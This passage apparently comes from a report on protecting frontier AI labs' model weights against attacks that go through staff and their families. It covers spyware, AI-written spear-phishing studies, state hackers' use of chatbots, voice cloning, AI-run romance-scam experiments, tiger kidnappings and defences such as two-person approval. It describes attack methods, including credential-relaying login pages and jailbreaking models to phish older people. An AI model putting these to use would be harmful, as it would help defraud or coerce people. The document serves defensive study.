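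The CNI legally intercepted the phones of two former members of the Catalan parliament, Carles Riera and David Fernàndez, according to declassified papers reported in July 2026 in Ara's *The CNI acknowledges that it spied on Carles Riera and David Fernàndez* (2026). The Citizen Lab had found a malicious message sent to Fernàndez but no infection, so the interception supports its view that it had undercounted. According to the papers, the interception of Riera's phone began in June 2020, but the researchers had dated an infection of it to before June 2019. Either someone else was responsible for the earlier infection or the CNI's admission is incomplete.

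The CNI denies spying on a third former member, although the Catalan police concluded that he was also a victim of Pegasus. *El Gobierno limita las investigaciones sobre el espionaje del CNI* (Solé Altimira, 2026) reported that the government has told judges that further details could compromise national defence. The courts are still investigating, and in October a Barcelona court backed the decision to treat the former CNI director as a suspect in the hacking of Aragonès's phone.

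A judge's approval matters to the legal case but doesn't protect relatives. A foreign intelligence service seeking a lab's secrets would not need approval from a court in the country where the employee's parents live.

### Newer spyware cases

Governments and spyware companies have continued to find ways into phones. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concluded with high confidence that the rector of the University of Belgrade, who had supported Serbia's student protests, was hacked with Pegasus spyware in 2026. Apple also warned a Serbian prosecutor who had investigated corruption that he had been targeted with spyware. Both men were of interest because of their own work, so neither case is relational targeting.

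In October 2026, researchers showed for the first time that online advertisements had delivered zero-click spyware. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the method infected devices used by at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists. Advertisements from the company behind the attack also appeared on devices inside government networks, though it is unclear how many of those it infected.

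Spyware can get into even an official app store. *UltraMob* (2026), an analysis by the Italian digital rights association Osservatorio Nessuno, describes spyware spread through fake websites of Italian phone companies. Its iPhone version posed as a support app and stayed in Apple's App Store for six months, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026). A parent could easily install such an app if they thought their phone company had asked them to.

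Attacks on relatives will probably remain harder to document than attacks on the main target. A retired parent rarely has a reason to suspect spyware and ask a specialist to look for it, as a rector or journalist might.

### Protections for a household

**Updates.** The Catalan study found one zero-click exploit only on iPhones running iOS 13.1.3 or earlier, and Apple may have fixed the flaw in the next release. Updates cannot stop an attack on a flaw the maker does not know about, and a second exploit in the study worked for a time on phones with current software. But updates force attackers to keep finding or buying new flaws. Many families pass old phones on to children or grandparents, and some of these phones no longer receive updates. Replacing those phones may be the most useful thing a lab could pay for.

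In 2022 Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for iPhones, iPads and Macs. It blocks most kinds of message attachments, link previews, some web features and FaceTime calls from strangers, all of which attackers can exploit. In 2023 Citizen Lab researchers reported that some targets had received Lockdown Mode warnings of an attempted Pegasus attack, and that they had not seen that exploit succeed on a phone with the setting on. This evidence is encouraging, but it would not include an attack that got past the setting unnoticed. Some websites and shared photo albums stop working properly in Lockdown Mode, so a relative may switch it off unless someone explains what it is for. It makes most sense for the employees with the most sensitive access and the people they live with.

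Google offers Advanced Protection for Google accounts and as an Android setting. The account version requires a passkey or security key, limits which outside apps can read the account's data, and makes recovery slower and stricter. The Android setting, available since 2025, blocks apps from outside approved stores and turns on several other defences at once. The evidence for security keys also supports the account version, but it does little to show whether the Android setting stops spyware.

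A passkey checks the site's address as a security key does, but it is stored on a phone or computer. It costs nothing, and relatives may find it easier than a password. If Apple or Google copies it between a person's devices, it is only as safe as their Apple or Google account, so that account should get the strongest protection. Where the site allows it, the owner should also turn off login by text-message code, or an attacker can use that method instead.

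The large American phone companies offer a free carrier lock, which prevents anyone from moving a number to another SIM card or company until the account holder removes the lock. It has to cover every line on a family contract. Someone who takes over the phone account may be able to remove the lock, so the account also needs a strong login. There is little public evidence of how many thefts these locks prevent, but their main drawback is a short delay when somebody buys a new phone.

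Apple's warnings about spyware go to the owner of the account, who may be an employee's mother. She may mistake a real warning for a scam, since criminals often send fake security alerts. She can check by signing in to her Apple account directly, not through a link in the message. If the warning is real, she should tell the employee, preferably in person or from another device. The lab should have someone ready to help her, even though she isn't on its staff.

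## Experiments and campaigns with AI-written phishing and cloned voices

Spear-phishing means sending someone a deceptive message tailored to them in order to obtain a login or install malicious software. Attackers used to spend a lot of time researching each recipient and writing each message, which gave them a reason to concentrate on a few valuable people. Language models can now do both jobs for a few cents, so an engineer's parents or flatmates may be worth targeting too.

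### SweetSpecter and OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint reported that Chinese-speaking hackers had sent malicious emails to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organization, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*. Proofpoint did not name the organization. That October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reported that a suspected Chinese group of that name had targeted a small number of OpenAI employees. The two reports probably describe the same campaign, since their timing and pretext match.

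The hackers emailed employees at their work and personal addresses. They posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file that supposedly described the problem. Anyone who opened it would have seen a list of plausible error messages while malware installed itself in the background. The malware could take screenshots, copy files and run commands.

OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside security team. It contacted the employees and found that its filters had stopped the emails to their work addresses. OpenAI says the attack failed but doesn't separately say what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses, which an employer's filters don't normally cover. An attacker who writes to both addresses gets a second chance to reach the employee, through an inbox the employer can't see.

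The group also asked ChatGPT which topics would interest government employees and requested variations on a job-recruitment message. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group nothing it could not have found elsewhere, but OpenAI sells these models, and its judgment covers only those of 2024. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reported that the company had banned more accounts that overlapped with known hacking groups and seemed to serve Chinese intelligence. Someone had reportedly registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that also sent phishing messages.

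### Posing as an Anthropic employee

In February 2026 an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email that appeared to come from a senior Anthropic employee, asking for feedback on the military use of the company's model, Claude. The real sender was a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China (*Hallucinating Credibility*, 2026). From July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior technology official at the White House, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. It invited experts to join an invented panel on AI policy or to help with a Senate report on export controls, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026).

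Woollacott (2026), in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, explains that the first emails were harmless, but the hackers later sent people who replied a link to an imitation document-sharing page with a fake Microsoft login window. The page passed whatever they typed to the real Microsoft site and copied the password, the one-time code and the session cookie. A security key defeats such a page for the same reason it protected Cloudflare in 2022.

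The group approached fewer than ten people, at think tanks, universities and law firms. Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to know how the United States makes AI policy and was not trying to steal technology. Proofpoint linked the group to China based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. Neither Stan nor Woollacott reports any stolen logins.

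Advice to distrust unexpected links does little against this method, because the recipient is already corresponding with the person who sends the link. The recipient can instead check with the supposed sender through a phone number or address they had before the exchange began. The February email also shows that lab employees' names are useful as bait. A lab could tell its outside contacts which addresses its staff use, and ask them to report messages that claim to come from staff but use other addresses.

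### What Google found state groups doing with AI

Google can see some of what hackers ask its Gemini models. *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) summarizes the company's findings from early 2026, which describe state-backed groups using AI mostly to research people and write to them. A North Korean group used Gemini to profile valuable targets and look up job roles and salaries at major cybersecurity and defence companies. An Iranian group, APT42, used it to find official email addresses, research targets and their possible business partners, and understand local references in a foreign language.

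Another group, whose backers Google could not identify, asked Gemini to find email addresses and account credentials. Google later saw phishing attempts against the same accounts. This is better evidence than prompts alone because it connects the group's searches with an attack.

Google also describes "rapport-building phishing", in which an attacker exchanges several messages with a target before sending anything malicious. AI reduces the effort these exchanges take and removes the clumsy grammar that used to expose many of them. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it linked to these groups. It had not seen state hackers directly attack frontier models, and it found no evidence that the autonomous attack tools on sale in criminal markets could do what their sellers claimed.

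These findings show that state groups consider AI useful, but measuring how many more people the groups deceived because of it requires an experiment.

### Heiding's test of automated spear-phishing

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early controlled experiment. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

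| Group | What each person received | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary spam email, adjusted until it passed spam filters | 12% |
| Human expert | One email for the whole group, inviting students to join research projects | 54% |
| AI alone | An email the AI wrote for that person after searching public sources | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but a researcher could correct the AI's research or wording | 56% |

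Each group had about 25 people, so one extra click changes a rate by four percentage points. The difference between 54% and 56% is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between the control group and the others is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

In the study, the AI wrote a different message for each person, while the human experts wrote one message for everyone in their group. The study is often quoted as showing that AI matched human experts, but it didn't test what an expert could achieve by tailoring every email.

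The automated research was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers. For another 8%, the AI found the right person but little useful information, and for 4% it profiled the wrong person. The AI started with each volunteer's university and field, which helped it distinguish between people with the same name. An attacker can often get equivalent facts about a lab employee from a professional profile, and may find a relative's name and town on a people-search site.

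In the group with human help, the researchers changed the wording of about half the emails, usually by a word or two. The researchers later asked people why they had trusted an email, and about 40% of the answers in the two AI groups mentioned the personal details.

Each automated email cost about four cents. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers 34 minutes per person, two-thirds of it for research. They estimated that building the tool required 260 hours, or about $16,000 in wages. By their estimate, a criminal working for money would have to target between roughly 3,000 and 54,000 people before the tool paid off, depending on how many clicks led to a payment. That threshold would not apply to an intelligence service interested in one lab, because it would not need to make a profit.

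Only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have opened the email, so the click rates among people who read it were probably higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the work, reports the same click rates, which still reflect what models could do in 2024.

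### A test on 7,700 university employees

A far larger study found much lower rates. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues worked with a German university that already ran phishing exercises for its staff. The university warned its 7,741 employees about the exercise a week before the first emails arrived.

For 3,310 of the employees, small language models running on the researchers' own hardware searched the web for each employee's email address, compiled a profile from up to five pages, chose a fake sender and wrote a message. A phishing researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The rest got a generic email, written by a person for half of them and by AI for the other half.

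Ten percent of the people who received a personalized AI email clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails and 24% for personalized emails written by people. The AI models were much weaker than those a well-funded attacker could use. In a small trial with ChatGPT, the researchers got better profiles.

Czybik and colleagues say that personalization almost tripled the click rate, but the comparison is partly between different kinds of people. Everyone who got a personalized email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. Of the 600 people with public information who got generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the email and the amount of information. Among similar people, personalization probably came closer to doubling the rate.

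Employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to fall for a personalized email. About 6% of them clicked, compared with 12% or 13% of those with less. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it vaguely, whereas a short profile led to a short email about the few known facts. Stronger models may not have this weakness, but for now the result is a reason not to use the amount an attacker can find out about someone to judge how easily that person can be fooled.

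Each personalized email cost less than three cents and took about 45 seconds of computer time. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Heiding and colleagues ran through it. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better as a filter. It recognized 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm in a real inbox.

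Heiding's rate was five times as high, possibly because his volunteers had signed up to receive emails and had no warning of phishing, and because a stronger model wrote the emails. The German rate is probably a better guide to employees who have had security training, but it may be too low for an attack with a current frontier model. Other researchers avoid sending such emails to their targets. For instance, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studies emails built from social media posts. It cites the ethical problems of a live test and asks people to judge the emails instead, but their judgments can't be converted into click rates.

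### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) studied people who are more like lab employees' parents. The researchers recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each one to three AI-written emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Of the 268 emails sent, fewer than one in twenty led to a click.

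One person who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician. He told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

The study had no younger group for comparison, so the 11% can't show whether older people are harder to fool than students. The emails came from templates, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event, and the AI had not researched the recipients. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. Members of a computer club may also be more experienced than most people their age.

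An attacker targeting a particular lab would know more than the first name of an engineer's mother. A message to her about her son's new job or her grandchild's school would probably work better than one about free coffee, but this study did not test that.

### Cloned voices

Relatives are more likely to act on a phone call from someone they love than on an email from a stranger, and software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested how well people detect these imitations. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recorded responses per speaker.

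In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not know that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker. Listeners seldom confused two different people, even when the researchers chose similar voices, so they weren't just answering "same" to everything.

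Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which is a modest reason to keep a suspicious caller talking.

The listeners in the experiment had never met the speakers. A mother who has heard her daughter's voice for decades might notice something a stranger would miss, but a bad line, or fear during a faked kidnapping call, could make her less likely to notice it. The recordings averaged about five seconds, so the experiment does not show how convincing a clone would be in conversation.

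Later studies don't suggest that people can do much better. Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tended to label cloned voices as human. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not help them recognize it.

Families should therefore not rely on recognizing a relative's voice. If a call from a relative involves money, a code or an urgent secret, the person who answers can hang up and ring the relative's usual number. This works however convincing the clone is, and it delays a real call by about a minute.

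### A week of conversation

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI can do the slow early work of winning someone's trust, which could take East Germany's Romeo agents months. They looked at romance scams, in which criminals befriend or court people online for weeks and then persuade them to put money into fake investments.

The researchers had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI system set up to text like a human. They trusted the AI more, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, and did what it asked in 46% of cases, compared with 18% for the human partners.

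If every volunteer counted equally, that would be about ten people against four. The gap is large, but its true size is very uncertain with so few people. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with strangers, and a week is short compared with a real courtship. Someone who does a small favour in an experiment might still refuse to send a work document. The study makes it plausible that AI can take over the first weeks of messages, but not that it could replace an agent who meets the target in person.

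Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to take part, and found that language models were already in wide use. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on first contact and building trust, which consists largely of writing messages. One survivor said that workers had to find out a person's job, city, family background and daily schedule in the first few conversations. Managers used the answers to decide whether to continue. A spy targeting a lab employee or a lonely relative would want much the same facts.

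The researchers also ran romance-scam conversations through three popular safety filters, and none flagged any of them. The messages look harmless because most are friendly and supportive. A lab that scanned its employees' private chats would therefore find little, and it would lose their trust. A video call doesn't reliably verify an online friend either, since some scammers use face-swapping software or a stand-in. Labs would do better to teach staff and their families to stop and tell someone when a friend they have never met in person asks about work or wants them to install something.

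### What training achieved at a hospital

Companies commonly respond to phishing by training their staff. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They evaluated the annual security course and embedded training, which gives people a lesson immediately after they click on a simulated phishing link.

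Employees who had recently taken the annual course were about as likely to click as those who had taken it long before. Training improved results by only 1.7%, according to heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. Over the whole trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once and more than a quarter at least twice, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*, and one person fell for all ten.

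Interactive lessons did better than static ones, according to the University of Chicago's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Common Types of Cybersecurity Training*. People who finished an interactive lesson were less likely to click on phishing links later. But they may already have been more careful than colleagues who closed the page, so the lesson may not account for all of the difference.

Czybik and colleagues are more hopeful about training. About 4% of staff at the German university fell for generic phishing emails, down from between 5% and 7% in exercises the year before. The researchers think employees may have learned to recognize the usual tricks, but also mention holidays and unused accounts as possible reasons. This comparison between years is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

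A lab's one-evening briefing for partners and parents is unlikely to do more than repeated training did for hospital staff. Training may still be worthwhile if it gets people to report quickly, as Cloudflare's employees did in 2022. Relatives also need to know whom to call and that nobody will blame them for clicking.

### A household of four

As an illustration, suppose an attacker sends one email to each of the four people in an engineer's household, and each clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. With the click rates from Heiding's experiment, that chance is 40% for ordinary spam (*p* = 0.12) and about 96% for AI-written emails (*p* = 0.54).

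These figures greatly overstate the danger to model weights. People who live together do not decide independently, because they have similar habits and one who spots a scam may warn the others. If all four always reacted alike, the chance of at least one click would be the same as for one person, 12% or 54%.

The click rates also come from university volunteers, not lab staff or their families. An AI can find plenty of material about a researcher who publishes, but perhaps almost nothing about a twelve-year-old. With the 10% from the German university, the result falls to 34%.

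Most importantly, the researchers counted clicks. After a click, the attacker still has to obtain a password or install malware, get from a private account or device into a work account, and get from there to the weights. Phishing-resistant logins, managed devices and approval by a second person can each stop the attack. Even for ordinary fraud, Heiding and colleagues assumed that only 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks would earn the attacker any money, and they had to take those rates from legitimate marketing.

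The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes the attacker sends each person only one email. At four cents each, he can send another every week, and more than half the hospital's employees clicked at least once in ten campaigns. He may also want something easier to reach than model weights, such as a partner's private email.

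## Bank robberies and kidnappings that used hostage relatives

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals take a hostage to force someone else, usually a relative of the hostage, to commit a crime for them. The crime is often a robbery at that person's workplace. The name refers to how the criminals stalk a household beforehand. Tiger kidnappings are the most violent form of threats against relatives, the fifth route through private life. Banks in Ireland and Britain have dealt with them for decades, and a lab can learn from what worked and what didn't.

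### Belfast, December 2004

On the evening of 19 December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two employees of Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. They held Chris Ward's parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend at Ward's home. Men in police uniforms came to the home of his senior colleague, Kevin McMullan, and said a relative had been in an accident. Then they put a gun to McMullan's head and drove his wife away.

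Both men were keyholders at the bank's cash centre in Belfast, where an underground vault supplied 95 branches and hundreds of cash machines, according to the Associated Press's *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*. The gang brought Ward to McMullan's house and questioned McMullan about the bank's security. On Monday the two men went to work at midday as usual, carrying mobile phones the gang had given them.

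After the bank closed, Ward took a bag with more than £1 million to a gang member at a bus stop. When no police appeared, the gang sent a van to the bank's vehicle entrance. McMullan and Ward entered codes to open two doors, filled the van with cash, and filled it again when it came back. No robber went inside. The police heard nothing until after 11 p.m., about three hours after the van had left.

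The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which reported to the British and Irish governments on paramilitary groups, put the loss at about £26.5 million. It concluded that the Provisional IRA had carried out the robbery, but the IRA denied this. No court has convicted anyone of the robbery itself.

Splitting access between two keyholders protects a vault against one dishonest or frightened employee. It failed in Belfast because the gang took hostages from both keyholders' families. Public accounts don't say whether either man could have opened the vault alone, but the gang evidently thought it needed both. The gang also knew the rota better than McMullan, who testified that he didn't know Ward was the second keyholder for that shift until the gang brought Ward to the house, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota*.

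The gang knew that McMullan had been to a lecture on kidnappings the week before, and told him to forget what he had heard there (The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*). Prosecutors said that when McMullan and Ward were alone on Monday morning, McMullan suggested calling the bank's confidential staff helpline and Ward strongly resisted (The Irish Times' *Court hears of duty rota swap before bank robbery*). In earlier interviews, Ward said he did not call because if you phoned the helpline, "your family were gone" (The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*).

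Almost a year after the robbery, the police arrested Ward and accused him of helping the gang, largely because a late change to the rota had put him on the shift. The case collapsed in 2008 after it emerged that other people could also have known who held the keys. The judge found him not guilty, but the bank had dismissed him, according to The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses*. Employees who expect to become suspects may be slower to report coercion. A lab should decide in advance how it will support a coerced employee while the police investigate.

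### Dublin, 2009, and the Irish figures

In February 2009 a gang in Ireland held a young Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend, her mother and a small child hostage overnight. In the morning it sent him to the bank's cash centre in Dublin with a photograph of the three at gunpoint. His colleagues helped him collect the money after seeing the photograph, so the gang needed to hold only one employee's family. He walked out with €7.6 million in laundry bags.

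The police learned of the robbery when the employee went to a police station after handing over the money. By the next day they had arrested seven people and found €1.8 million.

Irish banks had already agreed on detailed procedures for such cases with the police. In November 2009 the justice minister, Dermot Ahern, told Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2009), that the banks would take further measures. He kept most of them secret but said they included limits on access to cash.

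After the Dublin robbery, an opposition politician said that tiger kidnappings were happening almost every week. Police figures in the Oireachtas (2013) show six in 2009, though the figures cover only companies that had signed up to the agreed procedures.

| 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 (to November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

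The count for 2007 is doubtful, because the Oireachtas' *Crime Levels* (2010) gives one incident for that year instead of five. Still, the drop from 15 incidents in 2010 and 2011 to three in the next two years is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

In the 2013 answer, the minister gave no reason for the drop. The cash limits may have helped, but 2010, the first full year after Ahern announced them, was the worst on record. Banks may have needed time to apply the limits. Ireland had also passed new laws against criminal gangs and allowed courts to hear evidence from covert surveillance. There were so few incidents a year that arresting one or two active gangs could account for much of the drop.

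Ahern argued that the robberies would stop only if they failed. Jerry Buttimer, an opposition senator, replied that the minister was living in a fantasy world, since nobody with a gun to their children's heads would follow a protocol (The Irish Times' *Minister criticised over stance on tiger raids*). Buttimer's objection is strong against any procedure that relies on the victim to raise the alarm, but much weaker against a limit on what the victim can reach. In an Oireachtas debate (2010), Ahern said that banks should make it impossible for employees under duress to get at large amounts of cash, and that he did not blame those who obeyed the robbers.

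### Kidnappings for cryptocurrency

A person who keeps cryptocurrency in a private wallet can often send all of it within minutes without anyone's approval, and no bank can reverse the payment. A kidnapper therefore needs to frighten only one person, and only briefly.

France has had an unusually large number of these crimes. RTL's podcast series *Dans l'enfer des cryptorapts* counts 147 kidnappings or attempts linked to cryptocurrency since 2023. Judges have placed 88 people under formal investigation, more than ten of them minors.

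In January 2025 kidnappers seized a co-founder of the French cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger and his partner. In May another gang seized the father of a cryptocurrency entrepreneur in Paris. Each gang cut off a victim's finger, and the police freed all three people. Later that month, after attackers tried to abduct the daughter of another company's chief executive, the interior minister promised the industry a priority police line and home security checks.

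The attacks continued in 2026. In January, five men held a couple and their three children for 40 minutes near Le Mans to get an access code. Police detained seven suspects in November (Loupia, 2026, *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto*). In September, four hooded men held a family near Lens until the father transferred €40,000 (RTL, 2026, *Pas-de-Calais : une famille séquestrée à son domicile*). The gang was looking for someone who used to work in the crypto industry (Rahmoune, 2026, *Crypto : une famille séquestrée dans le Pas-de-Calais pour obtenir une rançon*), so leaving a sensitive job may not end the danger to a family.

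That month the French gendarmerie also arrested four people on suspicion of ordering kidnappings. Three of them allegedly ran the network over social media from prison, according to *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d'enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026). Like the handlers of Russia's disposable agents, these organizers risk little when the police catch the people they send. Arresting the attackers may therefore do less to prevent the next attack than arresting whoever hired them.

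Criminals have targeted relatives outside France too. In August 2024, a group of men abducted a couple in Connecticut because they believed the couple's son had a fortune in cryptocurrency, according to US prosecutors.

### Faked kidnappings

Criminals can also demand a ransom for someone they have not kidnapped. In December 2025 the FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* warned that scammers were altering photographs from social media and sending them to relatives of the people pictured, with a ransom demand. Some set the pictures to disappear so that the relatives had little time to notice errors such as a missing scar or a badly proportioned arm.

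The warning covers photographs and videos but does not mention cloned voices, which could make such a demand more convincing.

The FBI advises families to agree on a code word, save any images they receive, and always try to reach the supposed hostage before they consider paying. An attacker could fake a kidnapping in the same way to get a login from a lab employee instead of money. He could do it alone from another country, and try someone else if it failed. But the deception ends as soon as the employee reaches the relative, so even a short mandatory delay can defeat it.

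The Dublin gang's photograph was real, but someone could now fake a similar one in minutes. A colleague who receives such a picture can't be expected to judge whether it is genuine. The colleague should start the emergency procedure rather than approve the request, and that procedure has to protect any hostages.

### How the defences work

**Multi-party authorization** requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action, so an attacker gains little by coercing one of them. It is weaker if the attacker can find out in advance who the second person will be, as in Belfast, or if the second person approves out of sympathy, as in Dublin. An approver who works elsewhere and must follow a fixed procedure is harder to reach and to persuade.

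A time lock keeps a safe shut until a set delay has passed or a set time arrives, and nobody on the premises can open it sooner. The gang then has to hold its hostages for longer, which gives neighbours, colleagues and the police more time to notice. A two-hour delay would have seriously hindered the men near Le Mans, who stayed 40 minutes, but it would hardly have affected the Belfast gang, which held one family for about a day.

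**Cash limits** reduce what a gang can get even if every other defence fails. Northern Bank's vault was unusually full on the night of the robbery because it was the last Monday before Christmas. A bank can move surplus cash elsewhere or divide it among vaults that no single team can open.

A **duress signal** is a code or agreed phrase that an employee can use to secretly alert the police while appearing to obey the gang. Staff will use it only if they believe that the gang won't notice and that the response won't endanger their families. Ward plainly didn't believe this of the helpline. According to Ahern, the Irish procedures put the safe return of hostages ahead of arrests, and an employer has to make that clear to staff long before an attack. The signal should not cause an obvious refusal on the screen, since the gang may be watching or waiting on the phone.

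**Family instructions.** Relatives can learn to call the police station before letting in unexpected officers, and to obey rather than fight once a gang is inside. A daily message to a friend may reveal that something is wrong, but the Belfast gang guarded against this by having Ward's family contact people who might miss them on the Monday.

Duress signals and family instructions depend on terrified people remembering what to do, and a gang that knows about them can forbid their use. The other three measures still work when the employee does everything the gang demands. A lab should therefore tell its staff to cooperate with kidnappers and rely on the system to limit what the kidnappers can gain from that cooperation.

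### Whether the rule endangers more families

One objection to multi-party authorization is that it gives a gang a reason to take two families hostage instead of one. In Belfast the gang held five relatives of the two employees. If a gang goes ahead anyway, the rule makes the crime worse for the victims.

If each attack harms one family without the rule and two with it, the rule must prevent more than half of attacks to reduce the number of families harmed. That seems achievable, because taking over two homes on the same night requires more people and more knowledge, and gives the victims more chances to raise the alarm. This is a judgment, however, because the Irish figures do not include the number of households involved in each incident.

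The second kidnapping would be much harder if the approvers were in different cities. If they were in different countries, a gang would need a team in each.

The rule can deter only attackers who know about it. Someone who wrongly believes that an engineer acting alone can copy a model may take the engineer's family hostage and discover the mistake afterwards. A lab with this rule should therefore say publicly that no single employee can copy its weights, but keep the approvers' names and working hours secret. Ahern did something similar when he announced that banks were limiting access to cash but gave no details.

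### Fifty people or five

Reducing the number of people with access also helps, as a simple calculation shows. If, purely for illustration, each person has a 1% chance per year of being compromised, whether by threats, bribery or a stolen login, and these events are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance that at least two are compromised is that figure minus the chance of exactly one, which is *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

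| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

The first column of percentages applies if one person can copy the weights alone, and the second applies if the system requires two people. Going from 50 people to five and requiring two approvals reduces the risk from 39% to 0.1%, a factor of about 400.

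The two keyholders in the Belfast robbery were not compromised independently, because the gang needed both and so targeted them. If compromises were independent, the chance that a particular pair of employees would both be compromised in the same year would be one in 10,000. If a gang that takes one employee's family has a 50% chance of also taking the other's, the chance is one in 200, or 50 times as high.

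The table can also overstate the danger. Its 9% includes years in which a criminal steals one employee's login in March and a foreign service bribes another in October. Unless the two attackers work together, neither can satisfy a two-person rule.

The Belfast gang could plan because the rota fixed the pair in advance. A system could instead choose the second person at random after a request arrives. If a gang held the families of two people in a group of five and made one of them send a request, there would be a one in four chance that the system picked the other. In a group of 50, the chance would be one in 49. The table shows small groups as safer, but their approvers are easier to guess.

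A lab can avoid this conflict because approvers don't need to be able to copy anything. Five people could have access while 50 others take turns approving their requests. The system would also have to block repeated requests, or the gang could keep trying until it picked the approver they wanted.

### What carries over to model weights

No one is publicly known to have taken hostages to obtain model weights. An intelligence service would usually prefer a method that doesn't alert the lab, and an ordinary gang might struggle to sell a stolen model. But only a few companies have had models this valuable, and only for a few years, so the lack of cases is only somewhat reassuring.

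A limit on copying speed can work like a time lock. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most ten megabytes per second, copying it would take about 56 hours, more than twice as long as the Belfast gang held Ward's family. The limit has to be physical or controlled by people elsewhere, because a gang could force an administrator to raise any limit he can change. Someone also has to watch for the copying, since otherwise the gang can wait for it to finish.

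Northern Bank could make much of the stolen money harder to use. About £16.5 million was in new notes whose serial numbers it could announce, and by March 2005 it had replaced its notes with a new design. But about £10 million was in used notes that nobody could trace, so one writer on money laundering exaggerated when telling the Associated Press that the haul was "fundamentally useless".

A lab has no such remedy, because a copied model has no serial number to cancel and finding one copy does not show that there are no others. A bank can give up the money to save the hostages and hope that police recover some of it later, as Irish police did in 2009. If a lab gives up a model, the loss is probably permanent. Slow copying eases this dilemma, because the lab can let a transfer begin while police look for the hostages, and part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it.

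None of these measures protects know-how, because a researcher can describe a training method to a kidnapper from memory, without a delay or a colleague's approval. The closest equivalent to a cash limit is compartmentalization, which restricts what any one researcher knows.

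## How security clearances treat relatives abroad and close contacts

Banks try to limit what a frightened employee can hand over, and governments also try to predict who might give in to pressure. A US security clearance is the government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may have access to classified information. Relatives and close friends abroad can count heavily in that decision. People who want frontier labs to vet their staff more closely often have this system in mind.

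### What people have to disclose

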